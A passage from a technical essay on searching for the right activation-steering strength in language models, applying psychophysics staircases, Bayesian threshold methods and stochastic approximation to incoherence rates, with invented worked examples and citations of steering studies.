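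Such a vector would mislead even a search that uses all three labels. Suppose the target is negative sentiment, one of Hewitt's tasks, and the search tests too high a strength, where the vector steers toward something else. The output is coherent but lacks negative sentiment, so the judge labels it under-steered and the search raises the strength further. Reading a few outputs at each strength would reveal the problem, because the text would differ from unsteered text in an unexpected way.

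Hewitt trained his vector to behave like this, so his result may not apply to a difference of means, which comes from ordinary text. He replies that averages of activations are not especially natural either, that learned vectors steer better, and that anyone who relies on the distinction should define it precisely. His reply doesn't establish how often the problem arises in practice. The experiment shows that a model can respond to one direction in several unrelated ways, but Hewitt grants that other directions may behave linearly. For difference-of-means vectors, the smooth inverted U in ASTEER is better evidence of what to expect on average, though an average over many concepts could hide a few that behave irregularly.

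### Responses that are either intact or derailed

The curves so far have been averages, and an average may not match any actual output. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, a study of how models recover from steering, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) scored answers from 0 to 100. They found a bimodal response, in which answers tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed.

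Suppose an intact answer scores 90, close to the average for unsteered answers in that study, and a derailed one scores 0. If the average at some strength is 30, one answer in three is intact and two in three are derailed. No answer scores anywhere near 30. The variance is

⅓ × (90 − 30)² + ⅔ × (0 − 30)² = 1,200 + 600 = 1,800

and the standard deviation is its square root, about 42. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of outputs. To bring it down to 5 points takes 1,800 ÷ 5² = 72 outputs at that one strength. If the answers had instead clustered around 30 with a standard deviation of 10, four would have been enough.

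Telling two strengths apart takes more outputs. If one has an average of 30 and the other 40, about 150 outputs at each are needed for the gap to reach two standard errors. Small batches can be badly wrong. At a strength where a third of the answers are intact, all the outputs in a batch of five will be derailed 13% of the time. A search that treats such a batch as a precise measurement will reduce the strength when it should have left it unchanged.

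With only two possible scores, the 0-to-100 scale adds nothing to a yes-or-no label. An average of 30 just means that one third of the answers are intact. A method that uses yes-or-no labels therefore loses little by ignoring the scores. It also avoids searching for a strength at which every answer is moderately affected, which may not exist when the response is bimodal.

### How steep curves average into a gentle one

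One would expect bimodal scores if each prompt has its own narrow transition. In the invented example below, five prompts each go from 10% to 90% derailed within a range of about 0.04 in relative strength, but around different midpoints.

| Relative strength | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Prompt D | Prompt E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
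| 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 90% |

The average failure rate rises from 10% to 90% over a steering-strength range of 0.4, about ten times as wide as the range for any one prompt. Quality drops sharply for every prompt, but the average makes the decline look slow. At a strength of 0.3, prompt A always fails and prompts C, D and E never do, so the 30% average is not the risk for every answer.

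If each prompt's curve is a cumulative normal curve with spread *s*, and the midpoints are normally distributed across prompts with standard deviation *t*, the pooled curve is also a cumulative normal curve, with spread √(*s*² + *t*²). With *s* = 0.02 and *t* = 0.15, the pooled spread is 0.151, almost all of it from differences between prompts. We can't determine *s* and *t* from the pooled curve alone, because many combinations of the two give the same pooled spread.

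This affects how to divide a fixed number of outputs among prompts. If each prompt either always derails or never does at the chosen strength, four answers to the same prompt contain no more information than one. Four answers to each of 18 prompts then give a standard error of 10 points, compared with the 5 points calculated above for one answer to each of 72 prompts. Real prompts are less extreme, but a new prompt still usually adds more information than another answer to the same prompt.

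Direct measurements of single-prompt curves are scarce. ASTEER covers 150 concepts, 50 prompts, 63 strengths (45 for one kind of vector and 18 for the other) and 3 models, which makes 1,417,500 combinations. This equals its total number of outputs, so it seems to have one output per combination. A single output gives a label but not a rate, so the data cannot separate a steep curve from chance variation between samples. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that answers to multiple-choice personality questions changed in steps as α increased, but this is only weak support for steep curves in free text, because choosing from a few fixed options creates steps by itself. In the same experiment, describing a character in the system prompt removed the effect of steering at every α.

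Averages can also hide prompts that steering moves in the wrong direction. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that vectors with a positive average effect shifted a significant fraction of test cases the opposite way. Raising the strength until the average reaches a target may make those cases worse.

Pooling results across subject areas does, however, make estimates more precise. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) tested each layer and coefficient on 20 prompts in each of 20 subject areas. A rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points when estimated from the 20 outputs in one area, and 2.5 points when estimated from all 400. With the larger sample, researchers can choose one setting for a whole model, though it may not suit any of the 20 areas especially well.

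### Between the grid points, and beyond the models tested

A grid of strengths can miss a narrow working range. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) tested seven strengths for each of two kinds of vector, from 0.4 to 60 for the first and from 10 to 800 for the second. The two highest strengths for the first kind were 20 and 60. If a concept has no effect at 20 and breaks the output at 60, its working range might be anywhere between them or not exist. Braun and colleagues likewise tested nothing between 2 and 5, so the true peak of their topic scores could be at 3.

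In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), 20% of Qwen3.5-27B's answers to 313 prompts passed a coherence check at α = 3, and 1% passed at α = 5. According to the paper, this establishes neither a universal best strength nor a phase transition. An adaptive search could test 20 outputs at α = 4, and then at 3.5 or 4.5, instead of generating hundreds at strengths where nearly all of them fail the check.

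Some published curves omit conditions in which steering degraded the model's output. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered two models away from sycophancy and compared the results with those of random vectors. On Gemma, the effect was distinguishable from random by a coefficient of 1,000 and largest at 2,000. On Qwen, the curve was steeper, moderate coefficients were around 200, and some conditions were degraded at 500. The plots exclude degraded conditions. This prevents broken text from being mistaken for a change in sycophancy, but it also removes the data needed to locate the upper end of the working range.

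Most sweeps also steer at one layer. Bas and Novak used layer 15 for all 50 behaviors, and Fan and colleagues added each vector at a single layer. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) points out that the best layer often differs between behaviors and models. If steering a concept at one layer goes straight from no effect to collapse, another layer could still have a usable range of strengths. *Your LLM, Your Style* instead swept every layer in seven models, with a separate grid of coefficients for each layer.

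ASTEER's largest model has 3 billion parameters, and Fan and colleagues list model size as a limitation. Braun and colleagues tested models from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and found that larger ones stayed coherent and faithful at strengths that badly damaged smaller ones. They compared raw strengths, so some of the difference could come from the lengths of the vectors and activations. If the pattern holds for relative strength too, a limit measured on a 2-billion-parameter model would be too low for a 70-billion-parameter one, and a search on the larger model should include higher strengths.

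## Staircases and Bayesian threshold estimation

Finding the steering strength at which 10% of outputs become incoherent is much like finding the faintest tone a person can hear. In both cases, each test gives a partly random yes-or-no answer, and "yes" becomes more likely as the dose (steering strength or loudness) rises. Psychologists call the curve relating dose to the probability of "yes" a psychometric function, and the dose at which that probability reaches a chosen level a threshold. They estimate thresholds with two families of adaptive methods. Staircases move the dose up or down by a simple rule, while Bayesian methods assign a probability to every possible threshold and update those probabilities after each answer. No published steering study appears to have used either, so the evidence for them comes from simulations and experiments on human perception.

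### The one-step rule

The oldest staircase is the up-and-down method, which Dixon and Mood described in 1948. Engineers use it to find the shock that sets off an explosive half the time. For steering, the rule would be to generate one output, then lower the strength by one step if the output is incoherent and raise it by one step if it is coherent.

Let *p* be the incoherence rate at the current strength. The next move is down with probability *p* and up with probability 1 − *p*. The strength therefore drifts toward the point where the two probabilities are equal, which is 50% incoherence.

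Oron (2007), in *Up-and-Down and the Percentile-Finding Problem*, also gives the share of tests that end up at each strength. Over a long run, the moves up from one strength to the next must equal the moves back down, because a staircase cannot climb the same step twice without descending it in between. This gives a balance equation for each pair of neighboring strengths:

(share of tests at the lower strength) × (1 − *p* there) = (share of tests at the higher strength) × (*p* there)

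In the invented example from the first section, the incoherence rates at strengths 0.1 to 0.6 are 1%, 3%, 10%, 30%, 65% and 90%. According to the equation, 35% of the outputs are generated at strength 0.4 and 38% at 0.5, the strengths on either side of the 50% point. The rule finds the 50% point, but few people would accept that much incoherence.

### Rules for a 10% limit

To settle at a lower rate of incoherent outputs, the staircase has to step up less readily. *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971) describes a family of rules that change the level only after certain sequences of answers. The version for a rare event steps down after any incoherent output and steps up only after *k* coherent outputs in a row at the same strength.

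After arriving at a strength, the staircase next moves up with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. Otherwise an incoherent output comes first and it moves down. The two moves balance when

(1 − *p*)^*k* = 0.5, so *p* = 1 − 0.5^(1/*k*)

| *k* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherence rate at balance | 50% | 29.3% | 20.6% | 15.9% | 12.9% | 10.9% | 9.4% |

No value of *k* gives an incoherence rate of exactly 10%, but *k* = 6 comes close. In the invented example, a long staircase with *k* = 6 generates 46% of its outputs at strength 0.3, where the incoherence rate is 10%, compared with 17% for an even grid over the six strengths.

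This rule throws away information. Five coherent outputs followed by an incoherent one lead to the same step down as an incoherent output on the first try. Kaernbach (1991), in *Simple adaptive testing with the weighted up-down method*, proposed moving after every answer and making the steps unequal instead. The strength stops drifting when the average move is zero:

(1 − *p*) × (step up) = *p* × (step down)

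For a target of 10% incoherent outputs, the step down must be nine times the step up. For example, a coherent output could raise the strength by 0.01 and an incoherent one could lower it by 0.09. Kaernbach's printed equation swaps the two step sizes, but his worked example uses them correctly. He simulated 10,000 runs per condition to compare his weighted rule, aimed at 75% correct answers, with Levitt's two-in-a-row rule, which settles at 70.7%. The weighted rule needed about 10% fewer trials for the same precision and was less affected by badly chosen step sizes.

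Durham and Flournoy's biased-coin rule also reaches any target below 50%. After an incoherent output, the strength goes down one step. After a coherent one, it goes up one step with probability Γ ÷ (1 − Γ), where Γ is the target rate, and otherwise stays the same. For Γ = 10% that probability is 1/9, so the chance of a step up is (1 − *p*) ÷ 9, which equals the chance of a step down, *p*, when *p* is 10%.

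| Rule | After an incoherent output | After a coherent output | Balances at |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | Down 1 | Up 1 | 50% |
| Six in a row | Down 1 | Up 1 after the sixth in a row | 10.9% |
| Weighted | Down 9 | Up 1 | 10% |
| Biased coin | Down 1 | Up 1 with probability 1/9 | 10% |

Oron proved that the *k*-in-a-row rule concentrates its tests more tightly around the target than a biased-coin rule with the same target. In his numerical comparisons, the biased-coin rule also took roughly 20% to 40% more trials to settle. Those comparisons did not include targets as low as 10%, but the tighter concentration holds for any *k* above one.

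Another variant in Oron's thesis suits language models because they can generate outputs in parallel. It generates six outputs at one strength, then steps up if all six are coherent and down otherwise, so it has the same balance point as the six-in-a-row rule. It uses more outputs, since a sequential run can stop at the first incoherent one, but each step takes only one round of generation.

### Fifteen outputs of one staircase

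Here is an invented run of the six-in-a-row rule on the example curve, starting at 0.5.

| Outputs | Relative strength | Labels | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Incoherent | Down to 0.4 |
| 2–3 | 0.4 | Coherent, incoherent | Down to 0.3 |
| 4–9 | 0.3 | Six coherent | Up to 0.4 |
| 10–12 | 0.4 | Two coherent, then incoherent | Down to 0.3 |
| 13–15 | 0.3 | Two coherent, then incoherent | Down to 0.2 |

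The run deliberately started high because one incoherent output is enough for a step down. A staircase that starts at 0.6 typically reaches 0.3 after about six outputs, while one that starts at 0.1 would need at least 12. Starting high would endanger patients in a drug trial, but an incoherent output harms nobody.

The run should not stop here. Levitt recommends continuing until there have been at least six or eight reversals. Some researchers count a reversal when the direction of movement changes, which gives this run two, at 0.3 and then at 0.4. Others count any answer that differs from the previous one, which already gives it six. The two counts agree for the one-step and weighted rules, which move after every answer, but differ for the six-in-a-row and biased-coin rules. In the invented example, the direction changes about once every seven outputs, so six changes take about 40 outputs.

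The simplest final estimate is the average strength at the reversals, which Levitt recommends. Early reversals tend to lie on the same side of the target as the starting point, so they pull the average in that direction. In this run, all six reversals average 0.35, and the last four average 0.325. Oron argues that averaging only the reversals is generally worse than averaging the strengths of all the tests. In a mailing-list post, Kaernbach likewise advised averaging every level after the fourth reversal, though he remembered only slight differences between the methods.

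Neither average is reliable with steps this coarse. For the six-in-a-row rule on the example curve, the long-run average over all outputs is 0.278 and the average over changes of direction is 0.302, while the true balance point is about 0.305. The average over all outputs is too low because the staircase spends many outputs at low strengths before it gets six coherent ones in a row.

The labels can also be used to estimate the threshold. In this run, one of nine outputs was incoherent at 0.3, two of five at 0.4 and one of one at 0.5. A rising curve through these rates crosses 10% close to 0.3. Oron fits such curves with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls and assumes nothing else about its shape. Fifteen outputs are still too few for a reliable estimate. If the true rate at 0.3 were 30%, a sample of nine would contain at most one incoherent output about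 20% of the time.

Levitt suggests starting with large steps and shrinking them, an idea he takes from Robbins and Monro's stochastic approximation, the subject of the next section. By his figures, an initial step twice the best size reduces efficiency by 25%, while a step half the best size eliminates nearly all of it. He advises erring on the large side. In Oron's simulations, however, shrinking the steps did not always improve the result.

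### QUEST and Psi

A staircase procedure doesn't measure the uncertainty of its threshold estimate. Cox and de Vries (2015) point out in *A Bayesian binary classification approach to pure tone audiometry* that this leaves no objective basis for deciding when to stop. A Bayesian method tracks the uncertainty, so it can stop when the uncertainty is small enough.

QUEST, which Watson and Pelli published in 1983, starts from a prior, usually a bell curve around the experimenter's best guess for the threshold. It assumes the shape of the dose curve is known and only its position is unknown. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of each candidate threshold by the probability of that answer if the candidate were the true threshold, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It runs the next test at the candidate that is now most likely.

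Suppose the strength that produces 10% incoherence is 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, each equally likely before testing, and that the example curve only shifts left or right to match. The first test is at 0.3.

| Candidate for the 10% strength | Chance of an incoherent output at 0.3 | Probability after an incoherent output | Probability after a coherent output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30% | 70% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 23% | 35% |
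| 0.4 | 3% | 7% | 38% |

An incoherent output changes the picture a lot. A coherent one changes it little, since all three candidates predicted it.

The Psi method, which Kontsevich and Tyler published in 1999, gives the slope of the curve a prior as well as the threshold. As Bruin, Kosinka and Tursun (2024), in *NEST*, explain, it also replaces QUEST's choice of the most likely threshold with the test that should leave the least entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ALINE*, write this quantity, the expected information gain, as

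gain at strength *x* = average over possible answers of (entropy before the test − entropy after it)

With the three candidates above, the expected gain is 0.08 bits for a test at 0.3, 0.17 at 0.4 and 0.20 at 0.5. The best test for finding the 10% strength is therefore at a strength where more than 10% of outputs are incoherent. Each output gives more information about the curve's position where the curve is steep and both labels are common, and the 10% strength can then be calculated from that position and the curve's assumed shape.

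The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose a search correctly finds 50% incoherence at a strength of 0.46 and assumes that the 10% point is 0.16 lower, at 0.3. If the real gap is 0.24 and the curve is logistic, 19% of the outputs at 0.3 will be incoherent. *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds* reports the same problem in vision research, where a wrong fixed slope can bias the threshold estimate.

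Estimating the slope in addition to the threshold takes far more data. The information-based method in *Efficient Adaptive Sampling of the Psychometric Function by Maximizing Information Gain* needed about 30 trials to estimate the threshold and about 500 to estimate the slope with comparable accuracy. With a budget of 50 outputs and no earlier data on the slope, it is safer to keep the tests close to the 10% point, as a staircase does.

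### Lapses and judge errors

People sometimes press the wrong button however clear the signal is. Psychologists call the share of such errors the lapse rate. In steering, the judge makes the errors, and they can go in both directions. If the judge calls a share *g* of coherent outputs incoherent and a share *m* of incoherent outputs coherent, then

measured rate = *g* + (1 − *g* − *m*) × true rate

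For a low target, *g* matters most. With *g* = 4% and *m* = 0, a measured rate of 10% corresponds to a true rate of 6.25%, so a search targeting 10% settles on too weak a dose. With *g* = 12%, the measured rate is above 10% even without steering, so a staircase with a 10% target lowers the dose to zero. Judging a few dozen unsteered outputs before the search would reveal this problem.

Bayesian methods are especially sensitive to errors that their model doesn't allow for. Suppose an output at low strength has a 3% chance of being incoherent if the threshold is low and a 0.01% chance if it is high. A single "incoherent" label then favors the low threshold by 300 to 1. If the judge mislabels 1% of good outputs, the ratio should be only about 4 to 1. QUEST allows for this with a small fixed lapse rate, often 1%. A later version of Psi, described in the Palamedes Toolbox's *Psi or Psi-marginal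 adaptive method*, can treat the lapse rate as unknown and estimate it only as far as that helps find the threshold.

### How many tests these methods save

*The method of constant stimuli is inefficient* (Watson and Fitzhugh, 1990) used simulations to compare QUEST, which Watson co-invented, with a grid of five fixed levels. When the simulated experimenter's first guess at the threshold was typically off by 6 decibels, QUEST was 2.5 to 5 times as efficient as the best grid. For example, about 17 QUEST trials gave the same precision as 60 trials on fixed levels. The grid was less efficient because it had to be wide enough to cover an unknown threshold, so it included some levels where the answer was almost certain.

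The same simulations included a two-in-a-row staircase, whose performance depended on how the final estimate was calculated. It was about half as efficient as QUEST when Watson and Fitzhugh fitted a curve to all its answers, and no better than the grid when they averaged its last four reversals. Levitt was more optimistic, estimating that a good staircase comes within about 30% of the best possible precision. The two results are compatible because Levitt had in mind a staircase with well-chosen, shrinking steps. Watson and Fitzhugh's moved in fixed steps of 1 decibel, so it took at least 12 trials to correct a guess that was 6 decibels too high.

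The savings are also larger when the experimenter knows less at the start. Simpson argued in 1988 that fixed levels are as efficient as adaptive ones, but his simulations always put the true threshold inside the tested range. A steering researcher who already knows the right strength to within a factor of 1.5 would gain less than these figures suggest. One who has only a new vector and a range of relative strengths from 0.1 to 1 is closer to Watson and Fitzhugh's case.

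Simpson also designed an adaptive procedure, the step method, which beat fixed levels in simulations of fewer than 40 trials, but it was no better in bias or efficiency when people compared numbers of dots. People's attention and strategy change during a session, which simulations usually leave out. A language model with fixed weights does not tire or learn between separate conversations, so in this respect it is closer to the simulated observers.

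In the most recent comparison, *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026) simulated tests of depth perception with 60 to 120 trials. The two best methods, both versions of Psi-marginal, were 3.6 times as precise as testing at fixed levels at 120 trials. They also simulated participants who answer at random. When the methods allowed for a curve that falls again after its peak, testing at fixed levels produced a plausible threshold for more than half of these participants, while the best two methods did so about 4% of the time at 60 trials. Steering carries a similar risk, because a search that always returns a number will return one even for a vector with no real effect.

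### Why a staircase on the success rate runs away

Levitt lists four common assumptions behind these methods but calls only one essential for a staircase: the curve must rise steadily, at least over the range the staircase visits. The success rate does not rise steadily, but incoherence did in the sweeps by Fan and colleagues and by Bas and Novak.

Suppose someone wants the strength at which half the outputs succeed and uses the one-step rule, raising the strength after a failure and lowering it after a success. In the invented example, the success rates at strengths 0.1 to 0.6 are 4%, 20%, 50%, 55%, 30% and 8%. Below 0.3 most outputs fail, so the staircase correctly climbs. At 0.5 most outputs fail because they are incoherent, but the staircase still climbs. It stops at 0.6 only because that is the top of the range, and by the balance equation it eventually generates 75% of its outputs there,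 where 8% succeed.

A staircase on success can get stuck above the peak even if it starts at a low strength. The success rate stays near 50% between 0.3 and 0.4, so a short run of failures is enough to push the staircase past the peak, where further failures keep raising the strength. A staircase on incoherence comes back down, because most outputs at 0.5 and 0.6 are incoherent and each one lowers the strength.

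Bayesian methods fail in the same way if they assume a curve that only rises. Some people see depth less well when the two eyes' images differ too much, which gives their curve a peak. In simulations of such observers by Chopin and colleagues, every method that assumed a rising curve had a median bias above 4,000%, even with 120 trials. When the assumed curve could fall again, the bias was below 5%. Even when the true curve only rose, this flexibility made the two best methods only slightly worse at 60 trials and no worse at 120. A Bayesian search on the success rate should therefore allow for a peak.

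A simpler fix is a staircase that raises the strength after an under-steered output, lowers it after an incoherent one and keeps it the same after a successful one. It settles around the strength where under-steered and incoherent outputs are equally common, which is about 0.37 in the example. Over a long run, 84% of its outputs are at 0.3 or 0.4, the two strengths with the most successes. The staircase settles close to the peak of the success curve only if the under-steered share falls about as fast as the incoherent share rises, so the rule would need testing on real vectors. QUEST+, a newer framework that builds on Psi, allows any number of possible answers and could fit all three curves at once.

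### Independent outputs and mixed prompts

A language model that starts each conversation afresh cannot adjust to the pattern of earlier trials, so its outputs are independent of one another. Human answers are less so, because a listener may notice that the tone gets louder after every mistake and adjust to it. Reusing prompts, however, can make the model's outputs dependent too.

The six-in-a-row rule can miss its target by a wide margin if all six outputs come from the same prompt. Suppose each prompt either always or never produces incoherent outputs at a given strength, and the researcher draws one prompt at random for each step. If *p* is the fraction of prompts that produce incoherent outputs, the chance of six coherent outputs is 1 − *p*, not (1 − *p*)^6. The staircase then balances at 50% incoherence instead of the 11% the researcher expects. Drawing a new prompt at random for every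 output restores the intended target.

Using random prompts also removes the need to assume a single threshold. Oron treats each test as a draw from a population of thresholds, as in a trial where each patient reacts at a different dose. The staircase then finds the strength at which 10% of prompts derail, which is the right target for anyone who wants one fixed strength for every prompt.

Several fragile prompts in a row can still skew a short run. In one of Oron's simulated examples, a series of low thresholds kept two of the staircases mostly below their targets for about 15 trials. Levitt suggests interleaving two staircases at random, which keeps listeners from guessing the rule. In steering, one staircase could start at a low strength and the other at a high one. If they do not meet, either the runs are too short or the curve does not rise steadily.

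With QUEST, mixed prompts also affect the choice of slope. In the earlier calculation, each prompt's curve had a spread of 0.02, but the pooled curve's spread was 0.151. Suppose someone measures the slope on one prompt and uses it for all of them. At a strength 0.1 below the midpoint, the chance of an incoherent output is below one in a million on the narrow curve but about one in four on the pooled curve. A few ordinary incoherent outputs would then make the estimate badly wrong, while its reported uncertainty would be very small.

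## Stochastic approximation and bisection with noisy answers

A staircase with fixed steps never settles, because a single incoherent output moves the strength as far after a thousand outputs as it did at the start. Shrinking the steps lets the search settle, but if they shrink too quickly, it can stall before it reaches the target. In *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, Robbins and Monro (1951) worked out how fast the steps can shrink without stalling the search.

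### Steps that shrink

Their rule is

α(*n* + 1) = α(*n*) − *a*(*n*) × [*Y*(*n*) − target]

where α(*n*) is the strength of test *n*, and *Y*(*n*) is 1 if the output is incoherent and 0 if it is coherent. The gain *a*(*n*) is a positive number that the researcher chooses in advance. With a constant gain, the rule is Kaernbach's weighted staircase. Robbins and Monro let the gain shrink, subject to two conditions:

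*a*(1) + *a*(2) + *a*(3) + … is infinite

*a*(1)² + *a*(2)² + *a*(3)² + … is finite

The first condition lets the search travel any distance. If each gain were half the one before, the gains would add up to only twice the first, and a search that started too far away could never reach its target. The second condition makes the random part of the movement die out, which would not happen with a constant gain. The usual choice, *a*(*n*) = *c*/*n*, satisfies both, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit while 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65.

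Robbins and Monro proved that the strength then converges to the target if the curve never falls and has a positive slope at the target. They assumed nothing else about its shape. The rule also works with batches, with *Y*(*n*) as the share of incoherent outputs in the batch.

Cheung (2010), in *Stochastic Approximation and Modern Model-Based Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, points out that engineers and financial analysts routinely use stochastic approximation, but clinical researchers seldom do. Trials usually test a short list of fixed doses, and rounding a continuous method's output to those doses does not always give a good design. Steering strength can take any value, so it does not require this rounding.

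### How precise 100 outputs can be

The best gain is 1/(*n* × slope), where the slope is that of the incoherence curve at the target. With that gain, the variance of the estimated strength approaches

*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*n* × slope²)

where *p* is the target rate. If all *n* outputs came from exactly the right strength, the measured rate would have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and dividing by the squared slope converts that into a variance in strength. In the long run, then, the search loses nothing by having to find the target first. Yu, Banerjee and Ritov (2025), in *The Root Finding Problem Revisited*, note that this variance matches the theoretical lower bound.

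In the invented example, the incoherence rate is 3% at a strength of 0.2, 10% at 0.3, 30% at 0.4 and 65% at 0.5. The slope at 0.3 is about (0.30 − 0.03) ÷ 0.2 = 1.35. At the 50% point, between 0.4 and 0.5, the slope is 3.5.

| | 10% target | 50% target |
|---|---|---|
| *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Slope | 1.35 | 3.5 |
| Standard error after 100 outputs | 0.022 | 0.014 |
| Outputs for a standard error of 0.02 | 123 | 51 |

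Estimating the strength to a given precision takes about 2.4 times as many outputs for the 10% target as for the 50% target. Labels vary less at 10%, but the curve is so much flatter there that more outputs are still needed. The search for the 10% point is more precise when measured by incoherence rate instead of strength. After 100 outputs, it typically ends within 3 percentage points of its target rate, compared with 5 for the 50% search.

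### A badly chosen gain

Nobody knows the slope before the search, so the gain is a guess. If the guess is *k* times the best gain and *k* is above one half, the variance is *k*² ÷ (2*k* − 1) times the minimum. If *k* is below one half, the error shrinks like 1/*n*^*k*, which is slower than the usual 1/√*n*.

| Gain relative to the best | Outputs needed relative to the best gain | Extra outputs to halve the error |
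|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Grows without limit | 16 times as many |
| 0.39 | Grows without limit | 6 times as many |
| 0.75 | 1.13 times | 4 times as many |
| 1 | 1 | 4 times as many |
| 2 | 1.33 times | 4 times as many |
| 4 | 2.29 times | 4 times as many |

A gain four times too large roughly doubles the number of trials needed for the same precision, while one four times too small makes the search almost useless. It is easy to set the gain too low. A researcher who measures the slope in the steep middle of the example curve and uses it for a 10% target gets a gain 0.39 times the best one (1.35 ÷ 3.5).

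*An Extension of the Robbins-Monro Procedure* (Venter, 1967) estimates the slope during the search and adjusts the gain to match. But a good search concentrates its tests near the target, and tests at nearly the same strength provide little information about the slope. According to Yu and colleagues, the error in the slope estimate shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(log *n*), where *n* is the number of outputs. At that rate, halving the error left after 100 outputs would take a total of 100 million outputs.

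Ruppert and Polyak found a simpler remedy around 1990, which is to shrink the gain more slowly than 1/*n*, for example like 1/*n*^0.7, and use the average of the tested strengths as the final estimate. The larger steps correct a bad start sooner, and averaging removes the extra noise they cause. In the long run the average reaches the minimum variance even when the slope is unknown. In a short search it makes sense to leave the early strengths out of the average, as Kaernbach advised for staircases.

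### The first few steps

All these formulas describe long searches, and with a 10% target a search can go badly wrong at the start. The best gain in the example is 0.74/*n*. Suppose the search starts at exactly the right strength, 0.3. The first output has a 10% chance of being incoherent. If it is, the rule lowers the strength by 0.74 × 0.9 = 0.67, to −0.37, where the vector pushes the model in the opposite direction. A coherent output at step *n* raises the strength by only 0.074/*n*, so returning to 0.3 would take more than 12,000 coherent outputs in a row. If the researcher does not let the strength fall below zero, returning to 0.3 would still take 87 coherent outputs in a row.

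*Efficient Robbins-Monro Procedure for Binary Data* (Joseph, 2004) gives a milder example from Wetherill, who simulated the method in 1963. With a 25% target, one unlucky answer at the start takes at least 30 steps to undo. Wetherill found that the method worked quite well for 50% targets and very poorly for extreme ones.

Joseph's version replaces the target in the formula with a number *b*(*n*) that starts between the target and 50% and moves toward the target. It also picks each gain to minimize the expected squared error after the next step. The researcher must supply the slope and a typical error for the starting strength. In Wetherill's example, Joseph's version recovers in five steps instead of 30. In the invented example, with a typical starting error of 0.15, *b*(1) is 20%. A first incoherent output then lowers the strength by 0.16 instead of 0.67, and 14 coherent outputs reverse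 that drop.

Joseph derived his formulas for a cumulative normal curve but proved that the search converges for other shapes too. In *A Skewed Version of the Robbins-Monro-Joseph Procedure for Binary Response*, Wang, Tian and Wu (2015) report that Joseph's search improves on the original for targets between 10% and 90% but does poorly at 1%. A 10% incoherence limit is therefore at the lower edge of that range.

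Batching also makes large early moves less likely. With ten outputs at a strength of 0.3, there is a 39% chance that exactly one is incoherent, which leaves the strength unchanged. The strength would drop by 0.67 only if all ten were incoherent. The long-run variance depends only on the total number of outputs, so batching doesn't increase it, but a search limited to 50 outputs would get only five moves.

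The Robbins–Monro rule also makes poor use of old data, since each step depends only on the latest label and the current strength. A researcher can instead fit a curve to all the labels so far and run the next test at the strength where the curve crosses the target. According to Joseph, Tian and Wu, Wu showed in 1985 that this works much better than Robbins–Monro for yes-or-no data, and Young and Easterling confirmed it in extensive simulations in 1994. Curve fitting can lose this advantage if the assumed curve has the wrong shape. A researcher can get part of the benefit by running Robbins–Monro and fitting a curve at the end.

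### Climbing to a peak

A success or failure does not show which way to move, so the Robbins–Monro rule cannot find a peak from those labels alone. The slope of the success curve does show the direction, because it is positive below the peak and negative above it. In 1952 Kiefer and Wolfowitz published what Weisstein, in *Robbins-Monro Stochastic Approximation*, describes as a finite-difference version of the method. It estimates the slope from two tests, one on each side of the current strength:

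α(*n* + 1) = α(*n*) + *a*(*n*) × [*S*(α(*n*) + *d*(*n*)) − *S*(α(*n*) − *d*(*n*))] ÷ 2*d*(*n*)

Here *S* is 1 for a successful output and 0 for any other, and *d*(*n*) is the distance from the current strength to each of the two tested strengths. That distance has to shrink during the search. Otherwise the search settles where the two tested strengths succeed equally often, and the peak is halfway between them only if the curve is symmetric.

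As the two tested doses get closer together, their success rates become harder to tell apart. In the invented example, the success rate is 20% at 0.2, 50% at 0.3 and 55% at 0.4. With one output at 0.2 and one at 0.3, only the stronger dose succeeds 40% of the time and only the weaker one 10% of the time, so most moves go in the right direction. Between 0.3 and 0.4, the figures are 27.5% and 22.5%, and the search does barely better than a random walk. Halving the distance between doses roughly halves the difference in success rates but leaves the noise unchanged, so detecting the difference takes four times as many outputs.

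With the best schedule for a smooth curve, the error shrinks like 1/*n*^(1/3), compared with 1/√*n* for a threshold, so halving the error takes eight times as many outputs instead of four. Better scheduling cannot remove this kind of gap. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht proved in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* that methods with only noisy values are unavoidably slower than methods that can observe slopes. The practical loss is smaller than the error in strength suggests, because strengths near a flat peak succeed almost as often as the best one.

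The three labels that made the staircase on success work also work here, because they turn the peak into a threshold. Let *Y* be −1 for an under-steered output, 0 for a successful one and 1 for an incoherent one, with a target of zero. The Robbins–Monro rule then settles at the same balance point as that staircase, about 0.37 in the example. At that point, the variance of *Y* is 0.47 and the slope of its average is 4.5, so the standard error after 100 outputs is about 0.015.

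### Bisection that never discards anything

In ordinary bisection, one wrong answer eliminates the half of the range that contains the target. If each answer is correct 80% of the time, the chance of eight correct answers in a row is 17%.

Horstein's probabilistic bisection keeps the whole range and changes how likely each part of it is. Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016), in *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*, describe the procedure. It starts with a probability distribution over the possible targets and repeats these steps:

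1. Test the median, the strength with half the probability on either side.
2. Get an answer, correct with probability *p*, about whether the target is higher or lower.
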